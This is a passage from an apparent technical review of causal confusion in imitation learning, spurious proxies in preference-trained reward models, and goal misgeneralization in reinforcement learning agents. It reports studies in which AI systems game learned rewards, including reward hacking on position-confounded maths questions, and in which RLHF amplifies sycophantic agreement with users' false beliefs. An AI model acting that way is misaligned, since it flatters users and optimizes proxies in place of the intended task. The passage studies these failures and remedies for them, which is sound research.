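Withholding the earlier observation doesn't solve the problem, because clones that saw two observations still outperformed those that saw one in five of the six tasks. Removing all information about the previous action from the network's internal features would also remove information needed to predict the correct next action, since the two actions have so much in common. Wen and colleagues instead added a second network, the adversary, which is trained to predict the previous action from both those features and the correct next action. The policy's first layers are trained to make that prediction fail. Because the adversary already receives the correct next action, removing what the two actions share would not make its prediction worse, so the layers remove only the information specific to the previous action. A further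 penalty limits the total information the features carry.

The full method raised the clone's reward from 293 to 1,086 on Hopper and from 592 to 1,296 on Walker2d, a two-legged walker. The experts earned 1,780 and 2,428. With 100 trial interactions, the causal search of de Haan and colleagues scored 145 and 474 on the same tasks. Wen and colleagues attribute these low scores to its autoencoder, which failed to disentangle the observations.

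Choosing between policies by their prediction error can favor the one that earns less reward. On Hopper, the adversary alone raised the mean squared error on held-out expert actions from 0.0009 to 0.0095, but it also raised the reward from 293 to 683.

The method works only if the designers know beforehand that the previous action is the nuisance, which is what the causal search was meant to find out. Wen and colleagues also report that they had not yet achieved significant gains with images.

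### Confounding or covariate shift?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that these policies fail but reject the causal explanation. They attribute the failure to *covariate shift*, a difference between the inputs a policy receives in training and in use. According to the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the learner usually deviates a little from the expert, which takes it into states that the expert rarely or never visited, where it deviates further.

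Their argument depends on what the learner observes. X and A are confounded if p(A | do(X)) differs from p(A | X). In the invented recording, these differ if X is the light alone: the driver brakes in 95% of the frames where the light is on, but would brake in only 20% of frames if the light were switched on in all of them. However, the network's input also includes the road. With a pedestrian ahead, the driver brakes in all 190 frames with the light on and in all ten with the light off. Once X includes the pedestrian, the light makes no difference and there is no confounding. The rule "brake for pedestrians" also predicts the driver's action in all 1,000 frames, compared with 980 for the light.

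This means the brake light nearly always coincides with the expert's braking, but the demonstrations do include situations where the two differ. Spencer and colleagues note that with unlimited data covering every situation, cloning recovers the expert's policy. They found no true confounder in de Haan and colleagues' experiments, because those experiments recorded every variable. On their account, a network relies on the light when it has too few demonstrations or cannot represent the expert's policy exactly. Its few errors then fall mostly in the frames that matter, and feedback from its own actions multiplies them.

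An earlier theorem bounds how much errors can multiply. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε per step, an episode has T steps, and each bad step adds at most 1 to the total loss. A cloned policy's total loss can then exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. If the learner can query the expert in the states the learner reaches, the bound is uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss. For ε = 0.001, T = 1,000 and u = 1, the bound is 1 with querying and 1,000 with cloning. A bound of 1,000 doesn't rule out a policy that gets every step wrong after an early mistake.

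Spencer and colleagues distinguish three levels of difficulty. If the network can represent the expert's policy, more data is enough. If it can't, and the expert never visits some states that the learner will reach, somebody has to query the expert. The middle level covers tasks where the expert visits all those states at least occasionally. For these, they propose giving more weight to demonstrations that resemble the situations the learner gets into. A simulator can reveal those situations without further queries to the expert.

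They also cloned standard experts with and without the previous action, using 25 demonstrations per task and averaging the rewards over seven runs:

| Task | Expert | Clone | Clone that sees the previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −4.9 | −4.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |

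The previous action did no harm in MountainCar, although de Haan and colleagues had found clear harm there. Spencer and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger optimization and a different network. The previous action may still do harm in other environments. In the table, the Walker2d clone lost 17% of its reward, but the runs varied so much (±1,491) that this could be chance.

More demonstrations could help distinguish the two accounts. The gap between policies with and without the nuisance variable should close as the data and the network grow if the learner sees everything the expert uses, but remain if the expert responds to something the learner can't see. De Haan and colleagues' results partly fit the first pattern, since some of their confused networks caught up when given more demonstrations. The networks that never caught up are consistent with either account, because no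 experiment has unlimited data.

Spencer and colleagues concede that a hidden cause would ruin the policy even with unlimited data. The road hazard in the brake-light example might be such a cause. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard as the confounder, because it makes the driver brake, which turns on the light. That description fits if the camera misses the hazard, or if the driver brakes because of a horn that no microphone recorded.

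*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) includes an experiment with a hidden cause. A four-legged robot walks through a windy maze, and the imitator does not observe the robot's heading, only a compass reading that the wind disturbs. Methods that rely on the compass treat the wind's effect as a change of heading and learn policies that steer the robot into walls when the wind changes direction. Causal methods leave the compass out and navigate by position, joint angles and velocities. More recordings made in the same wind would not reveal the heading.

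Later authors have mostly treated the two problems separately. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026), for example, reserves "causal confusion" for false correlations that arise without any latent variable, and treats imitation with hidden confounders as a separate field. In that usage, Spencer and colleagues are right about the brake light as long as the pedestrian is in view, and their objection is mainly to the word "causal". In practice, though, designers need demonstrations of the rare frames to deal with covariate shift, and a different kind of information to deal with a hidden cause.

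### What newer remedies add to the demonstrations

Expert queries and trial runs can be expensive or dangerous, so later methods use other sources of information. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the designers' freedom to choose where each demonstration starts. If they set the starting state at random, no earlier event links the nuisance variable to it. In the driving example, they would place pedestrians at random distances before the driver touches the brake, so the light at that moment would be unrelated to where the pedestrians stood.

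For each feature of the first observation, the algorithm looks for a variable of the starting state that correlates both with the feature and with the expert's actions over the next few steps. If it finds none, it hides the feature from the policy. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations and under their assumptions, the algorithm never hides a feature that influences the expert. It may still keep some that don't. They assume, among other things, that the expert attends only to features that depend on the underlying state.

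They tested the method on CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, after adding a square to the image whose colour showed the previous action. The algorithm hid the square, and the policy did almost as well as one trained on images from which a person had removed it. On Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, a gap between the two policies remained, probably because the features were not fully disentangled. The method can't help if the nuisance feature is missing from the observations or inseparable from something useful.

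Where a person looks is another source of information about which parts of an image matter. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded people's gaze during 1,160 minutes of play across 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. They then trained a network to minimize both the usual error in predicting the action and the difference between the image regions where the network was most active and those where the person looked. The trained policy needs no eye tracker. The method assumes that irrelevant things do not attract the expert's gaze, which the authors admit is not always true.

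Gaze improved scores over plain cloning by an average of 13.0% in the ordinary games and 27.1% when the previous action was printed on the screen as a digit. The larger gain is what one would expect if players ignore the digit. Gaze recovered only part of the loss the digit caused. In Q*bert, for example, plain cloning scored 8,646 on the ordinary screen and 3,597 with the digit, and adding gaze raised the score with the digit to 5,840. In the driving simulator, the gain was about 8% on both familiar and unfamiliar routes. In two games that the authors examined more closely, the method still worked reasonably well with gaze data for only a fifth of the demonstrations. They note that it is not designed for the copycat problem. Although gaze can show that a player ignored a digit in the corner, it can't show that the player chose an action for some reason other than the previous action.

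Teachers can also say what matters. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, consider a robot that learns to pick up a coffee cup from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands next to the cup. Unlike the brake light, this is an exact coincidence, and a little algebra shows why more demonstrations don't help. Let c and b be the distances of the cup and the bowl from their usual places, and suppose the right movement is u = c. In every demonstration b = c, so any rule

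u = w₁c + w₂b with w₁ + w₂ = 1

fits perfectly. If the cup is later 10 cm from its usual place and the bowl 30 cm, the weights (1, 0) send the hand to the cup, the weights (0, 1) send it 20 cm too far, and equal weights send it 10 cm too far. Dai and colleagues derive the general version: one can add to the correct weights any others that give zero on all the training inputs, however many demonstrations there are.

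Trial runs in the same kitchen would not show which rule is right either. The imitating driver's own actions break the correlation between the light and the pedestrian, but the robot's movements do not separate the bowl from the cup. All the rules would earn the same return until somebody moved the bowl.

In CIVIL, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the relevant objects, which took users less than 15 seconds in a coffee-making task, and names other relevant things aloud during the demonstration. Training forces some of the network's features to reproduce the positions of the markers. The network learns its remaining features from images in which everything is blanked out except the objects the teacher marked or named. A second phase teaches the network to extract the same features from the full image, so that the robot needs neither markers nor speech afterwards. Dai and colleagues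 report that robots trained this way did better than those trained by several existing methods, especially in new scenes, and that users got better robots with CIVIL than with the other methods for the same amount of teaching time. The method relies on the teacher knowing what is relevant and remembering to mark or name it.

*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Causal-ACT, which needs no further input from the teacher. It applies the search of de Haan and colleagues to a modern robot policy that plans several actions at a time. The system trains the policy with random subsets of the features from a standard image network, then keeps the subset that performs best in interventions on the trained policy. In the simulated task, one robot arm passes a cube to another, and six irrelevant cubes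 lie on the table in every demonstration. When the experimenters removed the irrelevant cubes, the ordinary policy got much worse, even though the task had become no harder. Causal-ACT did substantially better, and about as well as a policy trained with deliberately varied scenes.

Chen and colleagues argue that the search does not need disentangled features, and they prove that the function from causes to action remains well defined when the features influence one another. This does not fully resolve the problem in the rotated MountainCar, where each number mixed causes with nuisance variables. A well-defined function of the true causes helps little if no subset of the available features contains only those causes. Their experiment suggests that the features of a standard image network can be separate enough in practice, at least for cubes on a table.

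### When copying is part of the right answer

Causal confusion also appears when people correct a robot that already works fairly well. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) keep a large pretrained robot model fixed and add a small network that corrects its actions. A human operator takes over whenever the robot is about to fail, and the small network learns from the difference between the operator's actions and those the large model had proposed.

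If the small network receives the large model's proposal as an input, it can learn to cancel the proposal. Suppose the large model proposes to move the gripper 5 mm to the right and the operator moves it 2 mm. The correction is 2 − 5 = −3. The network can produce the −5 by copying its input with the sign reversed, but it must then predict the operator's 2 mm from the images. When the system adds the correction to the proposal, the two fives cancel, so the large model contributes nothing and the small network has learned the operator's whole action from a few takeovers.

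Guo and colleagues prove that this is the exact solution of the learning problem. For any training data and any measure of error, learning the correction with the proposal as an input is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch with the same inputs. This follows because, for a proposal a and a predicted correction Δ, the error of Δ in predicting the correction equals the error of a + Δ in predicting the operator's action, and every policy can be written as a + Δ for some Δ. More data does not remove the copying, because the copied number is part of the target. In the brake-light recording, by contrast, each new stop is evidence against relying on the light.

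Their remedy is to withhold the proposal and tell the small network only how large a step it was. They compared the two designs in a simulated task in which a robot places a thermal pad on a target:

| System | Success rate | Coverage of the target |
|---|---|---|
| large model alone | 57.5% | 39.3% |
| with a correction that does not see the proposal | 95.0% | 80.4% |
| with a correction that sees the proposal | 40.0% | 50.9% |

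The system succeeded less often than the large model alone when it saw the proposal, though coverage improved. In many failed attempts, the gripper hovered over the target and moved slightly back and forth until time ran out. With the remedy, two hours of an operator's time raised the success rate on a real robot that puts plugs into sockets from 10.0% to 53.3%, over ten trials for each of three kinds of plug.

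The theorem conflicts less with Spencer and colleagues' view than it first appears to. A large enough network with enough demonstrations can learn the task well by cloning the operator. Unlimited data would remove the harm but not the copying. The harm comes from training a small network to do the whole task from a few takeovers, in situations where the large model has already failed.

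## Proxies in rewards learned from human preferences

An imitator that relies on the wrong feature has an error in its policy, but when designers train a reward on human comparisons, the reward itself can be wrong. A person sees two attempts at a task, such as two recordings of a robot or two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. A network called a *reward model* learns to score attempts to match these choices, and reinforcement learning then trains a policy to earn high scores. Developers of language models call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

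### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula. For two attempts A and B with total rewards r(A) and r(B), it gives

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

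Any feature that tends to differ between preferred and rejected attempts can help a reward model predict which one people prefer. Suppose the model scores answers by r = w₁ × quality + w₂ × length, and whenever one answer in the data is ahead by d in quality, it is also ahead by d in length. The scores then differ by (w₁ + w₂)d, so the data determine only the sum of the weights, as with the robot that always saw a bowl beside the coffee cup. If the best sum is 2, the weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) fit equally well. Gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero changes them by the same amount at every step and ends at (1, 1), so length counts as much as quality. That model would give a score of 5 to a padded answer with quality 1 and length 4, and a score of 4 to a brief answer with quality 3 and length 1. With the weights (2, 0), the padded answer would score 2 and the brief one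 6.

Quality and length rarely coincide exactly. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the same formula to a language model without a separate reward model. For small differences in score, they derive linear equations for the weights that unlimited data would produce. If the differences in quality and in length each have a mean square of 1 and their product averages 0.9, the equations become

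w₁ + 0.9w₂ = 2m₁ and 0.9w₁ + w₂ = 2m₂

where m₁ and m₂ are the preferred answer's average leads in quality and length. With m₁ = 0.1 and m₂ = 0.09, quality gets a weight of 0.2 and length gets 0. If the judges lean slightly towards long answers, so that m₂ is also 0.1, both get about 0.11. A tiny bias in the judges has moved half the credit to length, and more comparisons by the same judges would only confirm it.

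Moya and colleagues prove that the learned reward generically puts nonzero weight on the proxy. An important exception is when judges care only about quality and their errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, since the averages of their choices then lead to zero weight on length. This agrees with Skalse and colleagues' result that noisy comparisons can reveal a great deal about a reward if the noise has the assumed form.

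### Accurate rankings, poor behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested what happens when a policy is trained on a learned reward. In their three simulated tasks, a robot arm reaches for a target (Reacher), feeds a person with a spoon (Feeding) or scratches an itch on a person's arm (Itch Scratching). To get recordings of varying quality, they made an expert policy act at random for between 0% and 100% of its steps. Each task had a known true reward, which a program used to compare the recordings. Comparing every pair of 324 recordings gave 52,326 preferences.

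In the table, the first number in each pair is for the policy trained on the learned reward, and the second is for a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Score on the learned reward | Score on the true reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
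| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The fault lay in the learned rewards rather than in reinforcement learning, since each policy scored higher than the better-behaved one on the reward it was trained on. In Feeding, the true reward falls as the distance between spoon and mouth grows, but the reward model had learned to use the signed difference. Almost all the recordings approached the mouth from the front, where the two rewards agree. A spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth scores −10 under both, and a spoon at the mouth scores 0. A spoon 10 cm behind the mouth scores −10 under the true reward but +10 under the learned one, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

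This is worse than an ordinary classification error because reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest, which can take the policy to states that the recordings hardly cover. A reward model that misranks 2.4% of pairs would do little harm if it only had to rank similar pairs. In Reacher, high joint speeds happened to go with slightly higher reward, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. This made little difference at normal speeds, and the model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target. But the trained policy folded the arm and spun it so fast that the speed term outweighed the rest of the reward. An imitating driver reaches states where brake light and pedestrian no longer go together only by accident, whereas this policy earned more by reaching states where speed no longer went with success.

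Collecting more preferences helped more in some tasks than in others. With 780, 7,140 and 52,326 preferences, the success rate was 6%, 44% and 60% in Feeding, but only 4%, 5% and 10% in Reacher. In HalfCheetah, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the larger datasets produced a roughly correct reward.

Tien and colleagues also varied what the reward model observed and how reliable the comparisons were:

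- Removing *distractor features*, which have no influence on the true reward, greatly improved the Reacher policy. It did not help in Feeding, where the model misused a feature that does matter.
- Noise in the preferences left held-out accuracy high but sharply lowered the true reward. A simulated judge who followed the Bradley-Terry formula mislabelled under 3% of pairs, and even this was enough. The benefit of such noise in theory depends on unlimited data that cover the relevant behaviour.
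- Hiding the food from the Feeding reward model cut success from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food. The policy could do without this information, but the reward model could not.
- In Itch Scratching, neither more data nor a larger network nor the removal of distractors produced a policy that scratched. Performance rose drastically when the experimenters added a feature that stated whether the robot had just scratched.

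Held-out accuracy was a poor predictor of policy quality throughout. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5%. Two remedies also failed. Penalising the policy for straying from the states in the recordings made the problem worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too. After fifty rounds of new comparisons, which included the latest policy's behaviour, the learned reward had low test error but still produced a poor policy.

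### Choosing which attempts to compare

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) had more success by choosing comparisons carefully from a fixed set of recordings. They built six small grid-world tasks with planted proxies. In three, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. Agents in the recordings tend to go straight to the goal and stop, so still water predicts success, although the water also settles if the agent stops anywhere else. In the other three, the goal's position or colour follows a pattern in 90% of training rooms but not in the test.

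The IMPEC method tracks uncertainty about the reward model's weights. It picks the recording whose place in a ranking would reduce that uncertainty most, then requests comparisons from the judge until it finds that place. The finished ranking gives a preference or a tie for every pair of recordings. Sorting 100 recordings takes fewer than 600 answers from the judge and yields 4,950 pairs.

| Task | Standard method | IMPEC |
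|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.90 ± 8.20 | 18.13 ± 2.15 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.17 ± 6.56 | 11.78 ± 2.82 |
| Lava | 8.70 ± 12.83 | 17.65 ± 1.97 |
| Lava, goal moves in the test | 3.51 ± 1.26 | 7.21 ± 2.20 |
| Fetch a key | 10.60 ± 2.85 | 11.52 ± 1.17 |
| Go to a door | 1.58 ± 0.31 | 1.67 ± 0.53 |

The figures are average true returns over five runs. The standard method's returns vary widely because the reward model learned the proxy in some runs, which happened less often with IMPEC. Five runs are few, and Chen and colleagues call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong". They also kept noise in the preferences low, and a wrong answer during sorting could misplace a recording relative to many others.

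### Length, style and agreement in language models

For language models, nobody can write down the true reward, so researchers look for proxies by changing one attribute of an answer and seeing how the score changes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one attribute while keeping the rest the same, and three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per attribute. Across the attributes, the preferences of reward models and language-model judges conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For reward models, the figure was above 50% for vagueness and jargon.

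These reward models' training data offers a partial explanation. When only one of two answers used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, though, the attributes had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with the reward models' preferences. The direction of a bias can also depend on the subject. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning*, standard reward models gave lower scores to longer solutions to math problems.

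*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also tests a planted bias, with the same sycophantic phrase added to the start of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. If each answer was chosen independently, the phrase appears only in the preferred answer in 64% of pairs and only in the rejected one in 4%. A reward model that used only the phrase would therefore add ln(64/4), or about 2.8, to the reward of any answer that starts with it.

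Optimization then amplifies what the reward model has learned. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) start from the ideal result of RLHF, which multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr) and rescales, where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favors high reward. They prove that agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common exactly when, among the original model's answers, agreement correlates positively with exp(βr). Suppose the original model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correction. With the same reward model, the share of agreeing answers rises to 41% when β = 1 and 76% when β = 4.

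### Counterfactual pairs

If quality and length always rise together in the data, designers can add pairs that differ in only one of them. In the two-feature example, a pair of equally good answers that differ by 1 in length has a score difference of w₂. Labelling it a tie makes the loss smallest at w₂ = 0. Together with w₁ + w₂ = 2 from the original comparisons, this gives the right weights, (2, 0).

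*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that builds both kinds of pair. A language model lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of these attributes. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. For ties, the method attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question. Neither answers that question, so differences in length or style should not affect the reward.

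On RewardBench, a test of how often reward models rank answers correctly, Crome did better than a standard reward model and RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. These are the percentages for one version of the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2:

| Reward model | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
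| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

With another base model, Qwen2.5-7B, the average gain over RRM was only 1.1 points. reWordBench paraphrases the test items or adds irrelevant text to them. The Gemma version of Crome did better on 21 of its 23 kinds of change, none of which the training had targeted.

Ties alone can also help. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the work of Moya and colleagues, describes a small language model that learned to recommend hotels from data in which irrelevant details, such as street numbers, almost perfectly tracked a hotel's value. The model chose correctly 92% of the time while the correlation held and 64% of the time when the experimenters reversed it. Adding ties that differed strongly in the irrelevant details, equal to 30% of the training set, raised accuracy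 under the reversed correlation to 87% and left accuracy under the original correlation unchanged.

Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already scores both answers equally, so *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) chooses the ties on which the model's scores differ most. In a similar hotel task with reversed correlations, training on 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties.

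All these methods require someone or something to choose which attributes matter. In the hotel tasks, the experimenters chose them when they wrote the data. In Crome, the language model chooses them, so the reward model learns the language model's standard of quality. Srivastava and colleagues got smaller but consistent gains when they used a weaker language model, which suggests that the method does not need the strongest available judge. However, the method would not correct a language model's mistake about what makes an answer good.

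Bharadwaj and colleagues chose the suspect attributes themselves and trained reward models to reject answers that exaggerated them. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before this training, the models had favored lists about as much as people did and sycophantic answers less, so they had no excess preference for either that needed correcting. The majority human preference is also a doubtful standard for sycophancy.

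Tie training does not require listing every proxy, because ties between answers that happen to differ in an unnoticed feature also reduce that feature's weight. But someone must still judge that two answers are equally good. In the comments on the tie training post, a co-author accepts that if people can at best judge how good an answer looks after careful inspection, ties can reduce reliance on how good it looks at first glance, but not on how good it looks after inspection.

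### Checking a repaired reward model

Removing one proxy can shift the policy to another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on a learned reward minus a penalty for length. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (pieces of words), as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged. A plausible reason is that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher.

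A fixed set of test answers cannot rule out a shift to another proxy. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful repair, a switch to another proxy and an overcorrection can all produce identical scores on such a set, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer. The difference appears only in the policy's behavior after optimization, as it did with the robots of Tien and colleagues. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repair methods, and none came with the evidence needed to certify success. They recommend optimizing at least two different starting models against the repaired reward, then measuring correctness together with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. This can rule out a switch only to the proxies that the evaluator measures.

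## Which goal reinforcement learning agents pick when two fit

The robot that moved its spoon to the back of a person's head was following an incorrect learned reward. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this experimentally, using Procgen, a set of simple video games in which a program generates the levels. They altered the games so that pursuing a proxy earned high reward in training, then tested the agents on levels where the proxy and the intended goal required different behaviour.

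### Coins, cheese, keys and shields

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives the only reward, 10, and ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, usually without collecting the coin. The coin had some influence, because the agent missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. The failure becomes much rarer if a few training levels have randomly placed coins.

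In another game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

In the keys and chests environment, collecting keys is the proxy, and it is a means to the intended goal of opening chests. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still tended to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, which only delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen.

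Shah and colleagues found a similar mistake in a game where the agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster runs into it. If the agent is carrying a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always around and shields were worth collecting. In a 200-step test, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Once the monsters were gone, an agent trained on 200-step episodes collected shields no more often than a random agent.

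The short episodes contained evidence about the right goal, since the agent sometimes earned reward for an apple and never for a shield. But an agent that always preferred shields would also have scored well in those episodes. The trained agent's behavior fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were near.

Langosco and colleagues suggest two conditions that are necessary for goal misgeneralization:

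1. The training environment is diverse enough to teach robust skills. Otherwise the agent memorizes sequences of moves and fails through incompetence in a new level.
2. Some proxy correlates with the intended goal in training but much less, or even negatively, in the test.

Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, so they are little help in predicting which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that are easier to learn, either because they depend on simpler features or because they bring reward more often. Keys fit the second description, since the agent must pick up a key before opening any chest.

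The same training can also lead different systems to different goals. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models on maths questions whose correct answer was always option A. Many models learned to choose A. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy on questions with shuffled answers fell from 82% to 31%, but the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems.

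### Moving right or moving to the wall

Running to the end of a CoinRun level fits more than one proxy. The agent's goal might be to move right, or to reach the wall that always stood beside the coin. To test which, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

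A different part of the same network had learned the other proxy. Langosco and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a network with two outputs. The *actor* chooses the actions. The *critic* estimates how much reward will follow from the current state, and training makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than the critic estimated. On 950 images from CoinRun levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. The actor then moved the agent on into states with lower estimates.

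Nothing in training required the actor and critic to agree about what lay beyond the wall. The coin ended every successful episode before the agent could go further, so moving right was a good way to reach the states that the critic valued. An engineer who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could go wrong in the same way even if its critic had learned the intended goal.

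### How far behaviour justifies talk of goals

The formal test that Langosco and colleagues propose for misgeneralization compares two explanations of an agent's path. According to one, the path comes from an *agent* that is trying to maximize some reward R. According to the other, it comes from a *device* that follows a fixed rule d, such as "turn left at a wall". Each explanation is an average over many candidates, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand:

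p_agent(path) = Σ p(path | R) × prior(R), summed over rewards R

p_device(path) = Σ p(path | d) × prior(d), summed over rules d

An agent that earns little of the intended reward meets the test if p_agent is larger than p_device, on average, for the paths it takes in the new environment. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal R given a path, which is proportional to p(path | R) × prior(R).

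The researchers checked the test in a 20-by-20 grid where any accessible square could be the goal. The test gave a probability above 0.999 that a path came from an agent if the path led straight to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, or if it found the goal wherever it was. The probability was 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorized route.

Langosco and colleagues produced these paths with simple programs that imitate each kind of behaviour, so the check covers only clear cases. In larger environments the sums quickly become intractable, and it is hard to choose a sensible prior over goals. The result also depends on which devices are allowed. Those in the grid could observe only the square ahead. A device that knew its own position could follow a table of moves that all lead to one corner, and its path would look the same as that of an agent whose goal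 is the corner. Only the low prior probability of that table would count against the device explanation.

Under Shah and colleagues' simpler definition, which applies to any learning system, a system's behaviour fits a goal if it does well at that goal. They count a system as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a few examples or brief extra training, would make it do the task well. One system's behaviour can fit several goals at once. In its training levels, the CoinRun agent's behaviour fitted getting the coin, moving right and reaching the wall. Once the coin had moved and the wall was permeable, its behaviour fitted only moving right.

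In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively. When a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or only secure it for later. Adding a condition to a goal produces another goal that may fit the same behaviour, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to choose between such goals without precise definitions. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness only describes how well a formal model fits a system.

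This objection applies to any claim to have identified the CoinRun agent's one true goal, but experiments can still rule out candidates. For example, what the agent did beyond the wall fits "it moves right" and rules out "it goes to the wall". Bellot and colleagues proved that an agent's behaviour in one environment can fail to determine its choice in another, so each further pair of candidates needs its own test levels.

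In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' mouse agents, which had been trained with the cheese always somewhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A formula using three distances, including the distance from that square to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was more drawn to cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the number of steps to it was the same. It pursued the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, so describing its goal as the corner is too simple.

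In a layer about halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity of these channels with activity recorded in another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in that maze, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. Changing one of the layer's 32,768 activations was often enough to send the agent to a part of the maze that the researchers chose.

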